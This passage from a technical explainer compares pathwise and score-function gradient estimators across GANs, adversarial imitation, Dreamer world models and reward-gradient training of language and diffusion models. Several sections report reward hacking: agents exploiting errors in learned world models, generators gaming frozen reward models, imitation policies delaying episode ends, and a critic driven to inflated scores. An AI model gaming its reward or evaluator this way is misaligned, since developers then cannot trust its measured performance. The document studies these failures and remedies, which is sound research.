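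An extra-gradient update can stop the cycling in the GAN example. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. Each update multiplies x² + y² by about 0.99, so x and y spiral in toward 0. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists extra-gradient and alternating updates among practical remedies for GANs, but notes that the classical convergence guarantees don't hold for neural networks.

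### Keeping the discriminator's slope usable

A generator also learns poorly when the discriminator's slope is nearly flat or extremely steep. The Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, needs an explicit limit on the slope. The original method imposed this limit by restricting the size of every weight. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), this biased the discriminator toward overly simple functions, and gradients could still vanish or explode.

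*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) introduced the gradient penalty instead, which adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ E[ (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)² ]

Here x̂ is a random point on a straight line between a real example and a generated one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, a slope of 3 adds a penalty of 40 and a slope of 0.5 adds 2.5, so training pushes slopes both above and below 1 toward 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends penalizing only slopes above 1, and reports more stable learning that depends less on λ. Both penalties act only at the sampled points, and *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that this leaves the slope unchecked in large regions.

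Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) proposed spectral normalization in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It limits the discriminator's slope everywhere by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Three layers that stretch their inputs by up to 4, 3 and 2 could together produce a slope of 24. After normalization, the limit is 1, as long as the functions between the layers have slopes of at most 1. The method adds little computation, and networks trained with it produced images as good as or better than those from earlier stabilization techniques. But it sets only an upper limit, so the slope can still be close to zero.

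Both methods can also be applied to critics and reward models, but they control how steep the score is and don't ensure that it rises in the right direction. They also don't necessarily stop cycling. In the one-number game, a slope held near 1 would keep moving x even after x reached the right answer.

### Imitating an expert

Adversarial imitation learning uses a discriminator to train a policy from examples of expert behavior. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains the discriminator to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and uses its output as the policy's reward. The environment isn't differentiable, so GAIL trains the policy with TRPO, a score-function method that preceded PPO. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while plain imitation never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

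GAIL needs few expert examples but up to 25 million steps in the environment. Later methods reduced this number with pathwise updates. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a network to predict the next state and passed the discriminator's gradient back through it to earlier actions. With four expert demonstrations on the Hopper robot, their policy scored 3,670, compared with 3,614 for GAIL in Ho and Ermon's results. Errors in the predicted states can bias this gradient, as *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) notes.

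*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used both a discriminator and a critic. The discriminator provides the reward at each step, and TD3 trains the critic and the actor on those rewards. This reduced the interaction with the environment needed for training by a factor of 10 on average. The method also puts a gradient penalty on the discriminator to keep it from overfitting.

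Kostrikov and colleagues found a weakness in adversarial imitation learning that retraining the discriminator doesn't fix. A common version of the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative, and the policy gets nothing after the task ends, so it can gain by delaying the end. In a three-state example from the paper, going back once before finishing gives a discounted return of about 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route, even with the best possible discriminator for that policy. They fixed this by also learning a reward for the state after the task ends.

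### Discriminators as rewards for image generators

Retraining an existing reward model as a discriminator can reduce reward hacking. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with a score-function method. They retrained PickScore to prefer a set of reference images whenever the generated images scored higher on average. The generator reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 Flow-GRPO reached with a frozen PickScore, but people preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons. With a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reached 21.84, barely above the original model's 21.70. Some hacking remained, since image quality was still worse than the original model's. The reference images also provided information about what good images look like, so retraining may not explain the whole improvement.

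*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both estimators with frozen and retrained evaluators, training FLUX.1-dev to imitate 13,000 images from a stronger generator. The table shows scores on UniGen-Bench, which tests how well images follow their prompts, and on HPSv3, a model of human preference. Before training, FLUX.1-dev scored 51.84 on UniGen-Bench and 8.71 on HPSv3. Plain fine-tuning on the 13,000 images raised these scores to 58.22 and 9.28.

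| Evaluator | Pathwise: UniGen | Pathwise: HPSv3 | Score-function: UniGen | Score-function: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model trained on the 13,000 images, after 50 steps | 59.76 | 10.18 | 55.81 | 8.03 |
| Retrained discriminator, after 400 steps | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |
| Frozen HPSv3 | 58.50 | 12.21 | 61.27 | 12.56 |
| Frozen HPSv3 plus retrained discriminator | 60.88 | 12.94 | 64.27 | 11.75 |

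Ma and colleagues saw reward hacking under both estimators when they used the frozen reward model trained on the 13,000 images. The reward rose while the other measures got worse, and by step 400 the pathwise run's UniGen-Bench score had fallen to 57.97. The retrained discriminator did better with both estimators, and adding it to the frozen HPSv3 model improved prompt following in both cases.

Score-function training did better than pathwise training with the frozen HPSv3 model, but worse with the other frozen reward model. With the retrained discriminator, score-function training improved faster but collapsed after about 450 steps, while pathwise training kept improving through step 2,000. Pathwise training was also more sensitive to the choice of discriminator. Its HPSv3 scores ranged from 10.28 to 12.35 across three discriminators, compared with 11.30 to 11.41 for score-function training.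 Ma and colleagues suggest that the weakest discriminator's gradients were easier to exploit, though that discriminator also had no access to the prompt. The two versions used different losses, and only the score-function version had a KL penalty, so the estimators alone may not explain these differences.

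## What happens when the gradient also passes through a learned model of the world?

Baram and colleagues passed a discriminator's gradient back to earlier actions through a network that predicts the next state. A world model predicts both the next state and the reward from the current state and action. A policy can therefore practice on imagined trajectories, choosing each action from the state the world model predicted after the last one. Because the world model is a neural network, backpropagation can also calculate how an early action affects rewards many steps later. This gradient depends on the slope of every prediction along the way. The policy can also exploit errors in the predicted states and in the critic.

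### A chain of Jacobians

Suppose for simplicity that the policy and the world model have no randomness. After H imagined steps, a critic V estimates the rest of the return:

J = r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(H−1) + γᴴ V(s(H))

The slope of the last term with respect to the first action is

γᴴ × ∂V/∂s(H) × ∂s(H)/∂s(H−1) × … × ∂s(2)/∂s(1) × ∂s(1)/∂a(0)

Each ∂s(t+1)/∂s(t) is a Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how each number in one state affects each number in the next, including through the policy's reaction to the earlier state. Multiplying the whole chain by ∂a(0)/∂θ gives a gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The rewards have similar but shorter chains, and the full gradient sums the contributions of every action.

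Backpropagation computes all these chains in one pass from the end. It starts with the critic's slope at s(H). At each earlier step, it multiplies the current slope by γ and the Jacobian, then adds the slope of that step's reward. Asadulaev and colleagues show that when there is noise, the result at step t equals, on average, the slope of the policy's value function at s(t). A critic's slope at any step can therefore replace the rest of the chain.

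### Slopes from the model, states from the real world

Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, extended this calculation to noisy policies and environments by treating the noise as an outside input, as the pathwise estimator does. Their three main algorithms differ in how far the gradient travels through the model:

- **SVG(∞)** follows the chain through a whole trajectory and needs no critic.
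- **SVG(1)** passes through the model once, then uses a critic's slope at the next state.
- **SVG(0)** uses no model. It follows the slope of a critic that takes the action as an input, like DDPG with a noisy policy.

Heess and colleagues used the model only to compute derivatives and took the states from real trajectories. For each recorded transition, they inferred the noise that would have made the model predict it, then evaluated the model's derivatives at the recorded state and action with that noise. Errors in predicted states therefore could not build up, although errors in the derivatives still could.

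One experiment compared SVG(∞), which backpropagates along real trajectories, with an otherwise identical method that backpropagates along imagined ones. In the task, a hand uses a spring to move a ball while random forces push the ball, and the only reward comes after 1,000 steps. SVG(∞) learned the task easily. The other method barely improved, because prediction errors accumulated until the imagined states were far from the real ones. Both methods sent the gradient back through 1,000 steps, so the number of steps alone can't explain the failure.

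In another experiment, on a simulated three-link swimmer, Heess and colleagues made the model's derivatives less accurate by shrinking it from 20 hidden units per state dimension to 5. SVG(∞) performed much worse with the smaller model, while SVG(1) performed as well as before. SVG(1) uses only the model's derivative with respect to the action, so it never multiplies one inaccurate Jacobian by another.

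### The first Dreamer

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, trained an actor entirely on imagined states. Their agent, Dreamer, turns camera images into a compact internal state, and its world model predicts the next internal state without drawing the image. Training repeats these steps:

1. Train the world model on recorded experience.
2. Starting from recorded states, imagine short trajectories with the current actor.
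3. Estimate the return from each imagined state.
4. Move the actor's weights up the gradient of those estimates.
5. Train the critic to predict the same estimates.
6. Use the actor in the real environment and record what happens.

The return estimate in step 3 mixes chains of different lengths, each of which ends in the critic:

R(t) = r(t) + γ [ (1 − λ) V(s(t+1)) + λ R(t+1) ]

At the end of the imagined trajectory, the critic's value V replaces R. With λ = 0, the estimate uses one reward and then the critic, and with λ = 1, it uses the critic only at the end.

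In step 4 the gradient passes through the world model but doesn't change its weights. If it did, training could raise the imagined return by making the model predict better outcomes for the same actions.

DDPG and SAC also train the policy through a critic's gradient, but their critics have to learn how each action affects all future reward. Dreamer's critic evaluates only states, because the world model predicts how actions lead to states. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, Dreamer averaged a return of 823 after 5 million steps, while D4PG, a successor to DDPG, averaged 786 after 100 million. The gradient through the dynamics may explain only part of this gain in data efficiency, since Dreamer could also train on many imagined trajectories for each real one.

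### How the Dreamer series changed its estimator

Later versions gradually replaced the pathwise update with score-function ones.

| Version | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Pathwise, with an approximation | Pathwise |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Score-function | Pathwise |
| DreamerV3, first version (2023) | Score-function | Pathwise |
| DreamerV3, revised version | Score-function | Score-function |
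| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Score-function, using only the advantage's sign | – |

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2 to play Atari games. Its actions and internal states are both discrete. A sampled discrete choice has no slope, so DreamerV2 used a "straight-through" gradient, which treats the sampled choice during backpropagation as if it were the vector of probabilities it was drawn from. The resulting gradient is biased. Hafner and colleagues expected the pathwise gradient to learn faster at first because it has low variance, and the score-function gradient to reach better solutions because it is unbiased. The score-function gradient is unbiased only for the imagined return, so errors in the world model affect it too.

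Hafner and colleagues tested an earlier version of DreamerV2 that mixed the two gradients, removing one at a time on 55 games. Removing the pathwise gradient improved results on 18 games and worsened them on 24. Removing the score-function gradient improved results on 5 and worsened them on 44, and the median score relative to a human player fell from 1.64 to 0.69. They suspect that the pathwise gradient contributed less because its straight-through estimate is biased. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about continuous actions, for which they found the pathwise gradient substantially better.

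The first version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DreamerV3, still used the score-function estimator for discrete actions and the pathwise gradient for continuous ones. The revised version uses the score-function estimator for both. Its ablations test other changes, such as how DreamerV3 scales returns, so they don't show how much the new estimator helped. PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* uses the score-function estimator by default but switches to the pathwise gradient for continuous policies that allow it.

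Dreamer 4, from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses an update called PMPO. It sorts imagined actions into those that turned out better than the critic expected and those that turned out worse, then minimizes

½ × (average log π over the worse actions) − ½ × (average log π over the better actions) + 0.3 × KL(policy, imitation policy)

Like training on preferred and rejected outputs, PMPO ignores how much better or worse each action was. Hafner and colleagues say this removes the need to rescale returns and keeps tasks with large rewards from crowding out tasks with small ones. They don't compare PMPO with a pathwise update. A pathwise update would have been awkward here because keyboard and mouse actions are discrete and the gradient would have to pass through a network of 1.6 billion parameters that runs four times per imagined frame.

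Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without acting in the game during training. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Training inside its learned world model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

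Pathwise training in imagination is still used. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) updates the policy by backpropagating the return through the world model's transitions.

### Why long chains fail

DreamerV2 imagines only 15 steps, but even over that many the gradient could explode or vanish. If each step's Jacobian multiplies a small change by 1.5, 15 steps multiply it by 1.5¹⁵, or about 438. If each multiplies it by 0.8, only 3.5% of it is left. Errors in the Jacobians also compound. If the model's Jacobian is 1.6 where the true one is 1.5, it is off by 7% at each step, but after 15 steps the gradient is 2.6 times as large as it should be.

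Exploding gradients affected image generators too, but physical systems can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) examined this on Ant, a simulated walking robot, using the simulator's exact derivatives. They moved the policy's weights along a random direction and recorded the loss. The loss changed smoothly when the simulation ran for a few steps but became jagged over longer runs. Averaging an eight-step loss over the policy's random choices made it smooth again, but the variance of the pathwise gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

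Taking more samples soon becomes impractical, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. Offsetting a 438-fold increase in scatter would take about 190,000 times as many. A score-function estimate uses only the returns, so its variance doesn't explode with the slopes if the returns are bounded. Metz and colleagues point out that ignoring the derivatives can therefore give a better estimate of the same gradient.

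Contact between objects causes a different failure. In one example from Suh and colleagues, the goal is to throw a ball at a pivoting bar so that it transfers as much angular momentum as possible. Hitting the bar further out transfers more, so the exact gradient pushes the ball outward until it misses the bar. With noise in the throw, some samples miss, and the average score peaks when the throw is aimed a safe distance inside the bar's end. The pathwise estimator leaves out the effect of the sudden drop in score at the bar's end, as it did with the jump in the arm's step reward.

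Learned dynamics have a similar limit on how much they can safely stretch the difference between two states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a bound on the error in a policy's estimated value, and this bound grows geometrically along the rollout. Over an endless rollout, the bound stays finite only if the discount factor times the model's largest stretch per step is below 1. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the model could stretch differences by at most about 0.3% per step. Ending the trajectory after 15 steps keeps the bound finite, but it still grows within those steps.

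### Shorter chains and smoother models

Gradients through dynamics can still be useful despite these failures. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes uses of differentiable simulators, including recovering material properties from video and designing a robot's body together with its controller.

One remedy is to use a critic instead of a long chain, as SVG(1) and Dreamer do. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with a version that had no critic and only added up the imagined rewards. Dreamer was much less sensitive to the length of the imagined trajectory. Its critic also accounts for rewards beyond the end of that trajectory, which the other version ignored.

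Another remedy is to weaken the gradient as it travels back. *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), which trains drones to fly through obstacles using differentiable physics, multiplies the gradient by a constant below 1 at every step. If each step would otherwise multiply the gradient by 1.5, a constant of 0.6 would reduce that factor to 0.9. Over fifteen steps, the gradient would then shrink to 21% of its original size instead of growing 438 times larger. This deliberately underweights distant consequences. *Back to Newton's Laws* argues that this is reasonable for a drone, which can see only nearby obstacles and can't learn to avoid those outside its view.

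A third option is to make the dynamics smoother than the real ones. Suh and colleagues note that simulators often replace the sudden change in a friction force with a steep ramp. A narrower ramp is more realistic but makes pathwise estimates worse, so a neural network trained to be smooth may give a more useful gradient than exact physics.

Georgiev and colleagues tested this idea in *PWM* (2024). They trained a world model on recorded data from many tasks, then trained a policy for each task by backpropagating through the model. On tasks with up to 152 action dimensions, the policies outperformed methods that had access to the true dynamics. On a set of 80 tasks, they earned up to 27% more reward than earlier methods, without planning before each action. These results are good evidence that gradients through a learned model can work at scale, but they don't show that a smooth model is always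 better, because smoothing can also remove real features of the environment, such as the edge of the pivoting bar.

### Exploiting the imagined world

An actor trained inside a learned world model can exploit errors in the predicted states, the predicted rewards and the critic. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) splits the error in a policy's return into one term for the dynamics model and one for the reward model, so developers can decide which needs more data.

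Errors in the dynamics can produce a bad policy even if the reward model and critic are accurate. Suppose the one-joint arm's world model wrongly predicts that a very high torque makes the arm stop at its target. The reward model and critic correctly assign a high reward and a high value to an arm at rest on the target, but the actor still learns to apply a torque that makes the real arm overshoot. Comparing the critic's predictions with imagined returns would not reveal the problem, because both rely on the same false prediction.

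Ha and Schmidhuber measured a large effect of this kind in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent inside a learned version of a Doom level, where it had to dodge monsters' fireballs. When the world model's predictions had little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than a policy acting at random. It had found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing. Making the predictions more random lowered the imagined average to 918 and raised the real one to 1,092. As with noise in a policy's output, an exploit then had to work across many random variations to be worth learning.

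Ha and Schmidhuber trained their policy with an evolutionary method, which tries variations of the policy's weights and favors those with higher scores. This method doesn't use gradients through the model, so an agent can exploit a world model without access to its gradients.

Score-function training in imagination is also affected by the model's false predictions. Where score-function estimation and backpropagation through the model are both valid, they follow the same average gradient of the imagined return, including the part that comes from false predictions. Score-function training does avoid the exploding variance that comes from backpropagating through long chains of model steps.

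Tests of Minecraft world models give examples of such false predictions. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside each model. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the person had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures that the person hadn't built. An agent rewarded for building inside Oasis could therefore learn to place a few blocks and wait for the model to fill in the rest, whichever estimator was used to train it.

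Dreamer 4 takes two precautions against this. Half of its training data consists of sequences in which the player completes one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics only on the other half, which they sampled uniformly, because the model might otherwise have learned to predict success too often. The KL term in the policy update also keeps the actor close to human play, where the world model has the most data.

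Access to gradients can still make exploits easier to find. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that uses gradients to adjust both the actions and the intermediate states of a plan. The planner exploited the model's gradients with respect to the states, much as an adversarial attack alters an image. The paper's method therefore blocks those gradients and keeps only the ones with respect to actions. It also rewards each predicted state for being closer to the goal, so that every action gets a useful signal without backpropagation through a longer chain of steps. An actor has less freedom than this planner because it can reach a misleading state only through its actions.

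*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives a reason to expect such weaknesses. World models are trained to predict the next state, which does not ensure that their gradients are accurate. The paper's method searches for small changes to states and actions that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model on the changed inputs. This made the planner's objective smoother and its optimization more stable.

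A direct comparison of the two estimators would train the same actor with each one in the same world model and measure the gap between imagined and real returns. DreamerV2's ablation comes close, but it reports only scores in the real games. A low score in a real game could mean that the actor exploited errors in the model or that it failed to learn even in imagination.

New experience can correct a world model just as it corrects a critic. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes how DayDreamer applied the Dreamer method to physical robots and kept updating the world model while the latest policy collected data. Dreamer 4 trains only on recordings, so its world model gets no such correction.

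## Why are language models trained without reward gradients?

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler picks one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes the standard method, in which developers train a reward model on human preferences and then train the language model to maximize that reward with a score-function method such as PPO or GRPO. Pathwise training would need a gradient from the reward back to the language model's weights, and that gradient can be missing at two points.

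The first is the sampled token. If one weight changes slightly while the sampler's random draw stays fixed, the probabilities shift, but the sampler almost always picks the same token, so the reward doesn't change and its slope is zero. At a few weight values, the token flips and the reward jumps. As with the one-joint arm's step reward, the score-function estimator accounts for these jumps, but the pathwise estimator misses them.

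The second obstacle is the reward. Unit tests of the model's code, checks of its final answer against a known solution, and human ratings have no derivative. A reward model does have one, because it is usually a language model itself. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Its score varies smoothly with those numbers, so only the sampling step blocks the gradient.

For a single token, training could avoid sampling by scoring every token in the vocabulary and weighting each score by the token's probability. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to score.

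### Three tokens and two workarounds

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each embedding is a single number e, and the reward model computes (e − 1)².

| Token | Embedding | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The expected reward is 0.7. The model's weights determine the probabilities through logits, which are unnormalized log-probabilities. The slope of the expected reward with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability times (its reward minus 0.7). A correct update therefore raises the logits of A and C and lowers the logit of B.

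The simplest workaround is to give the reward model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by probability. Here that average is 0.7, close to the bad token B. The reward model scores it 0.09, although the mean reward for real tokens is 0.7. The reward's slope at that point is −0.6, so training moves the average down toward A and makes C less likely, even though C is as good as A.

Gumbel-softmax makes the blend resemble a real sample. Adding random numbers g from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities and taking the token with the largest sum gives an exact sample. Gumbel-softmax replaces "take the largest" with a softmax:

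share of token k = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, so that B has the largest sum. At a temperature τ of 1, the shares are 35%, 47% and 17%. At 0.1, they are 5%, 95% and almost 0%, much closer to a real token. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the bias in the gradient, but it also makes the gradient erratic, because the shares again change almost in a step as the logits change. At 0.01, the slope of B's share with respect to its own logit is practically zero for this draw, but it would be about 25 if B were nearly tied with one other token.

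With the straight-through gradient, which DreamerV2 used for its discrete states, the reward model receives the real sampled token, but backpropagation treats it as a probability-weighted blend of tokens. The scores are then correct, but the gradient describes the effect of changing a token slightly, while the policy can only replace it with a different token.

| Slope with respect to the logit of | A | B | C |
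|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | +0.15 | −0.21 | +0.06 |
| Blend | +0.21 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| Straight-through, if the sampler picks A | +0.70 | −0.18 | −0.52 |
| Straight-through, if the sampler picks B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-through, if the sampler picks C | −0.70 | +0.18 | +0.52 |

Averaged over the three draws, the straight-through gradient equals the blend's gradient, so it has the same bias but more variance. The two match here because this reward's slope is linear, but in general their biases differ.

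*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) measures the two errors as distances. The blend's error is its distance from the nearest real token, because the reward model was trained only on real tokens. The straight-through gradient's error is the distance between the sampled token and the blend. Both errors are zero when the language model is certain of the next token and tend to grow as its probabilities spread out. The paper's method, EntRGi, mixes the sampled token with the blend and gives the sampled token more weight when the language model is less certain. In the example, the entropy is 94% of its maximum, so the input would be 94% sampled token and 6% blend.

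### Where the workarounds have worked

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) used Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate rewards through models that generate DNA and proteins. A discrete diffusion model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills in the letters over many steps. The paper's method, DRAKES, replaces each sampled letter with a low-temperature blend of the possible letters, so the gradient can pass back through the steps. As with DRaFT, stopping the gradient partway often worked better than passing it back through every step.

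In the protein task, the model receives a three-dimensional shape and writes a sequence that should fold into it. The reward is a network's prediction of the protein's stability. A sequence succeeds if a second stability predictor classifies it as stable and a separate structure predictor indicates that it folds into the given shape.

| Model | Predicted to be stable | Folds correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
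| Before reward training | 36.6% | 90.9% | 34.4% |
| DRAKES | 86.4% | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| DRAKES without a KL penalty | 100% | 34.1% | 34.1% |

The best method that steered the original model without retraining it reached 63.6%. Without the KL penalty, every sequence looked stable but most no longer folded correctly, so the success rate fell back to where it had started. Similarly, in the DNA task, removing the penalty raised predicted gene activity from 5.61 to 6.44 but lowered the share of sequences that passed an independent test from 92.5% to 82.5%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare DRAKES with a score-function method, so these results show that relaxed gradients can work and can be exploited, but not whether they work better than the alternative.

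DNA has four letters and proteins have twenty, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Tejaswi and colleagues tried reward gradients on two diffusion language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. As the model writes a response, their method, EntRGi, repeatedly adjusts the logits of the masked positions to raise a reward model's score. On one benchmark, a separate judge model scored the responses 4.25, versus 4.15 for the best of four ordinary samples. Three or four adjustments per step worked well, but with more than four the judge's scores collapsed, a sign of over-optimization.

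They also trained the models to imitate their own guided responses. For the same number of training steps, this raised the reward by up to 0.90 more than a version of GRPO did. It was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings, because backpropagating through the reward model takes extra computation. The weight update is ordinary imitation, so this isn't fully pathwise training. The rewards in the training curves come from the same reward model that guided the responses, so the curves can't show how much of the gain was reward hacking.

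Besides the bias, there are practical problems. If the policy and the reward model divide text into different tokens, many tokens have no counterpart in the other model through which a gradient can pass. For one of Tejaswi and colleagues' models, only about half the vocabulary matched. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) warns that a reward model's gradients for individual tokens can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning. Its method therefore uses them only to propose tokens to insert into a response.

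### A language model that chooses its tokens last

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) avoids these workarounds by training a model that picks tokens only at the end. The model, ELF-B, has 105 million parameters. It turns Gaussian noise into token embeddings over many steps, usually 64, much as an image generator turns noise into a latent, then converts all the embeddings into tokens at once. Only this last conversion and the reward, which is 1 if a program accepts the finished answer and 0 if it doesn't, have no useful gradient.

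Each step before the last adds fresh Gaussian noise, so both estimators can train the same model. The score-function version works much like Flow-GRPO and uses eight responses per prompt.

The pathwise version uses a critic to supply the missing slope. The critic reads a half-finished response and predicts the probability that the program will accept the final answer. It is a copy of ELF-B, frozen during reinforcement learning, with a small trainable network on top. Each policy update picks one step from the middle of the denoising process, where the critic can already predict the outcome but the answer isn't settled. The update passes the critic's slope back through that step alone and adjusts ELF-B's weights to raise the predicted chance of success. This is the SVG(1) method with a denoising step in place of a world model. The critic's top network then trains on the outcomes of fresh responses.

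Han and colleagues built two kinds of critic. The pooled critic averages its internal features over all token positions before making one prediction, so at that stage its gradient pushes the features of every position in the same direction. The token-wise critic makes a prediction at each position and then combines them, so its gradient pushes each position's features in their own direction. Both critics learn only from whether the whole answer was right.

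The four tasks are puzzles. In Game24, the model must make 24 from four numbers, and in Countdown it must make a given target from four or five. In Knights-and-Knaves, it must work out which characters are lying. Han and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on solved examples. The table shows accuracy on test puzzles.

| Training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights-and-Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
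| Solved examples only | 42.8% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% |
| Score-function | 42.6% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 47.4% |
| Pathwise, pooled critic | 47.4% | 64.1% | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Pathwise, token-wise critic | 49.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 58.2% |

Pathwise training with the token-wise critic did best on every task, though its lead over score-function training on Sudoku is too small to be meaningful with about 1,000 test puzzles. The lead is clear on Game24 and Countdown, but the score-function runs used a simple recipe, and taking two clipped updates per batch, as PPO does, raised their Game24 accuracy to about 50–51%. The pathwise runs also used roughly two to five times as many model evaluations as the score-function runs.

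Score-function training did much better on GPT-2, an ordinary token-by-token model with 124 million parameters. When Han and colleagues trained it this way on the same puzzles, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 46.7% on Game24 and from 45.1% to 60.9% on Countdown, well above ELF-B's best result there. This helps explain why developers of token-based models have had little need for reward gradients.

The token-wise critic's advantage is harder to explain. Within incorrect Sudoku grids, it ranked wrong cells above right ones only slightly better than chance, so it doesn't reliably identify wrong tokens. When Han and colleagues tested both critics on the same fixed policy, the critics produced similar updates. But when the researchers swapped the critics between two runs early in training, each run ended at the level typical of its new critic. The advantage therefore develops while the critic and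 policy train together.

### Measuring the two gradients

To find out why score-function training gained so little on ELF-B, Han and colleagues measured both gradients on Game24 before any reinforcement learning. They randomly split a set of responses in half, averaged the gradient over each half and calculated the cosine between the two averages. As the number of responses grows, the cosine approaches 1 if the gradient contains signal and stays near 0 if it is all noise.

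| Gradient | 256 responses | 1,024 responses | 2,048 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, score-function | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| ELF-B, pathwise | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the average gradient divided by the typical scatter of single-response gradients. With 256 responses, pure noise would give a ratio of 0.063. The ratio was 0.061 for the score-function gradient and 0.177 for the pathwise gradient.

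The number of dimensions explains much of this gap. A Game24 answer takes up 56 positions with 512 numbers each, and ELF-B adds noise to all of them at 63 steps. That makes about 1.8 million random numbers per response, and the only signal about which of them helped is a single right-or-wrong result. GPT-2 makes one choice per token, and its score-function gradient reached a cosine of 0.35 using 1,024 responses. The pathwise gradient has no noise factor and gives almost no weight to numbers that barely affect the critic's output.

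A consistent gradient can still point the wrong way, for example if the critic has a systematic error. Han and colleagues therefore took one step from the untrained policy along each average gradient and measured how Game24 accuracy changed from its initial 43.0%. They expressed each step's length as a fraction of the distance that a full pathwise training run covers. A "raw" step uses the gradient unchanged, while a "normalized" step rescales it separately for each weight, as the first step of the AdamW optimizer does.

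| Step length | Pathwise, normalized | Score-function, normalized | Pathwise, raw | Score-function, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −2.1 | +0.4 |
| 1/4 | +4.2 | +1.2 | −13.1 | +0.3 |
| 1/2 | +4.4 | +1.6 | −43.0 | −2.1 |
| 1 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −43.0 | −2.1 |

A normalized pathwise step of the right length raised accuracy by about four points, while steps in a random direction changed it by less than one point. A raw pathwise step half as long as a full training run reduced accuracy to zero.

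Han and colleagues attribute the difference to how unevenly the gradient is spread, with 1% of the weights accounting for more than 90% of its squared length. In a raw step, those weights typically move about 9.5 times as far as they would in a normalized step of the same length, which moves nearly all weights equally. The raw step therefore leaves a few weights far from where the critic learned to make predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score-function gradient was just as concentrated and its raw step lost only 2.1 points. The pathwise gradient is probably also concentrated in weights that strongly affect the answer, so overshooting along it does more damage.

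Normalization didn't remove the need to keep retraining the critic. When Han and colleagues stopped retraining it, Game24 accuracy rose to 49.3% and then collapsed to 0.5%. The critic's score for the training responses rose from about 3 to over 80 on a log-odds scale, where 3 already means a 95% chance of success, while their true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Starting with a better critic didn't prevent the collapse.

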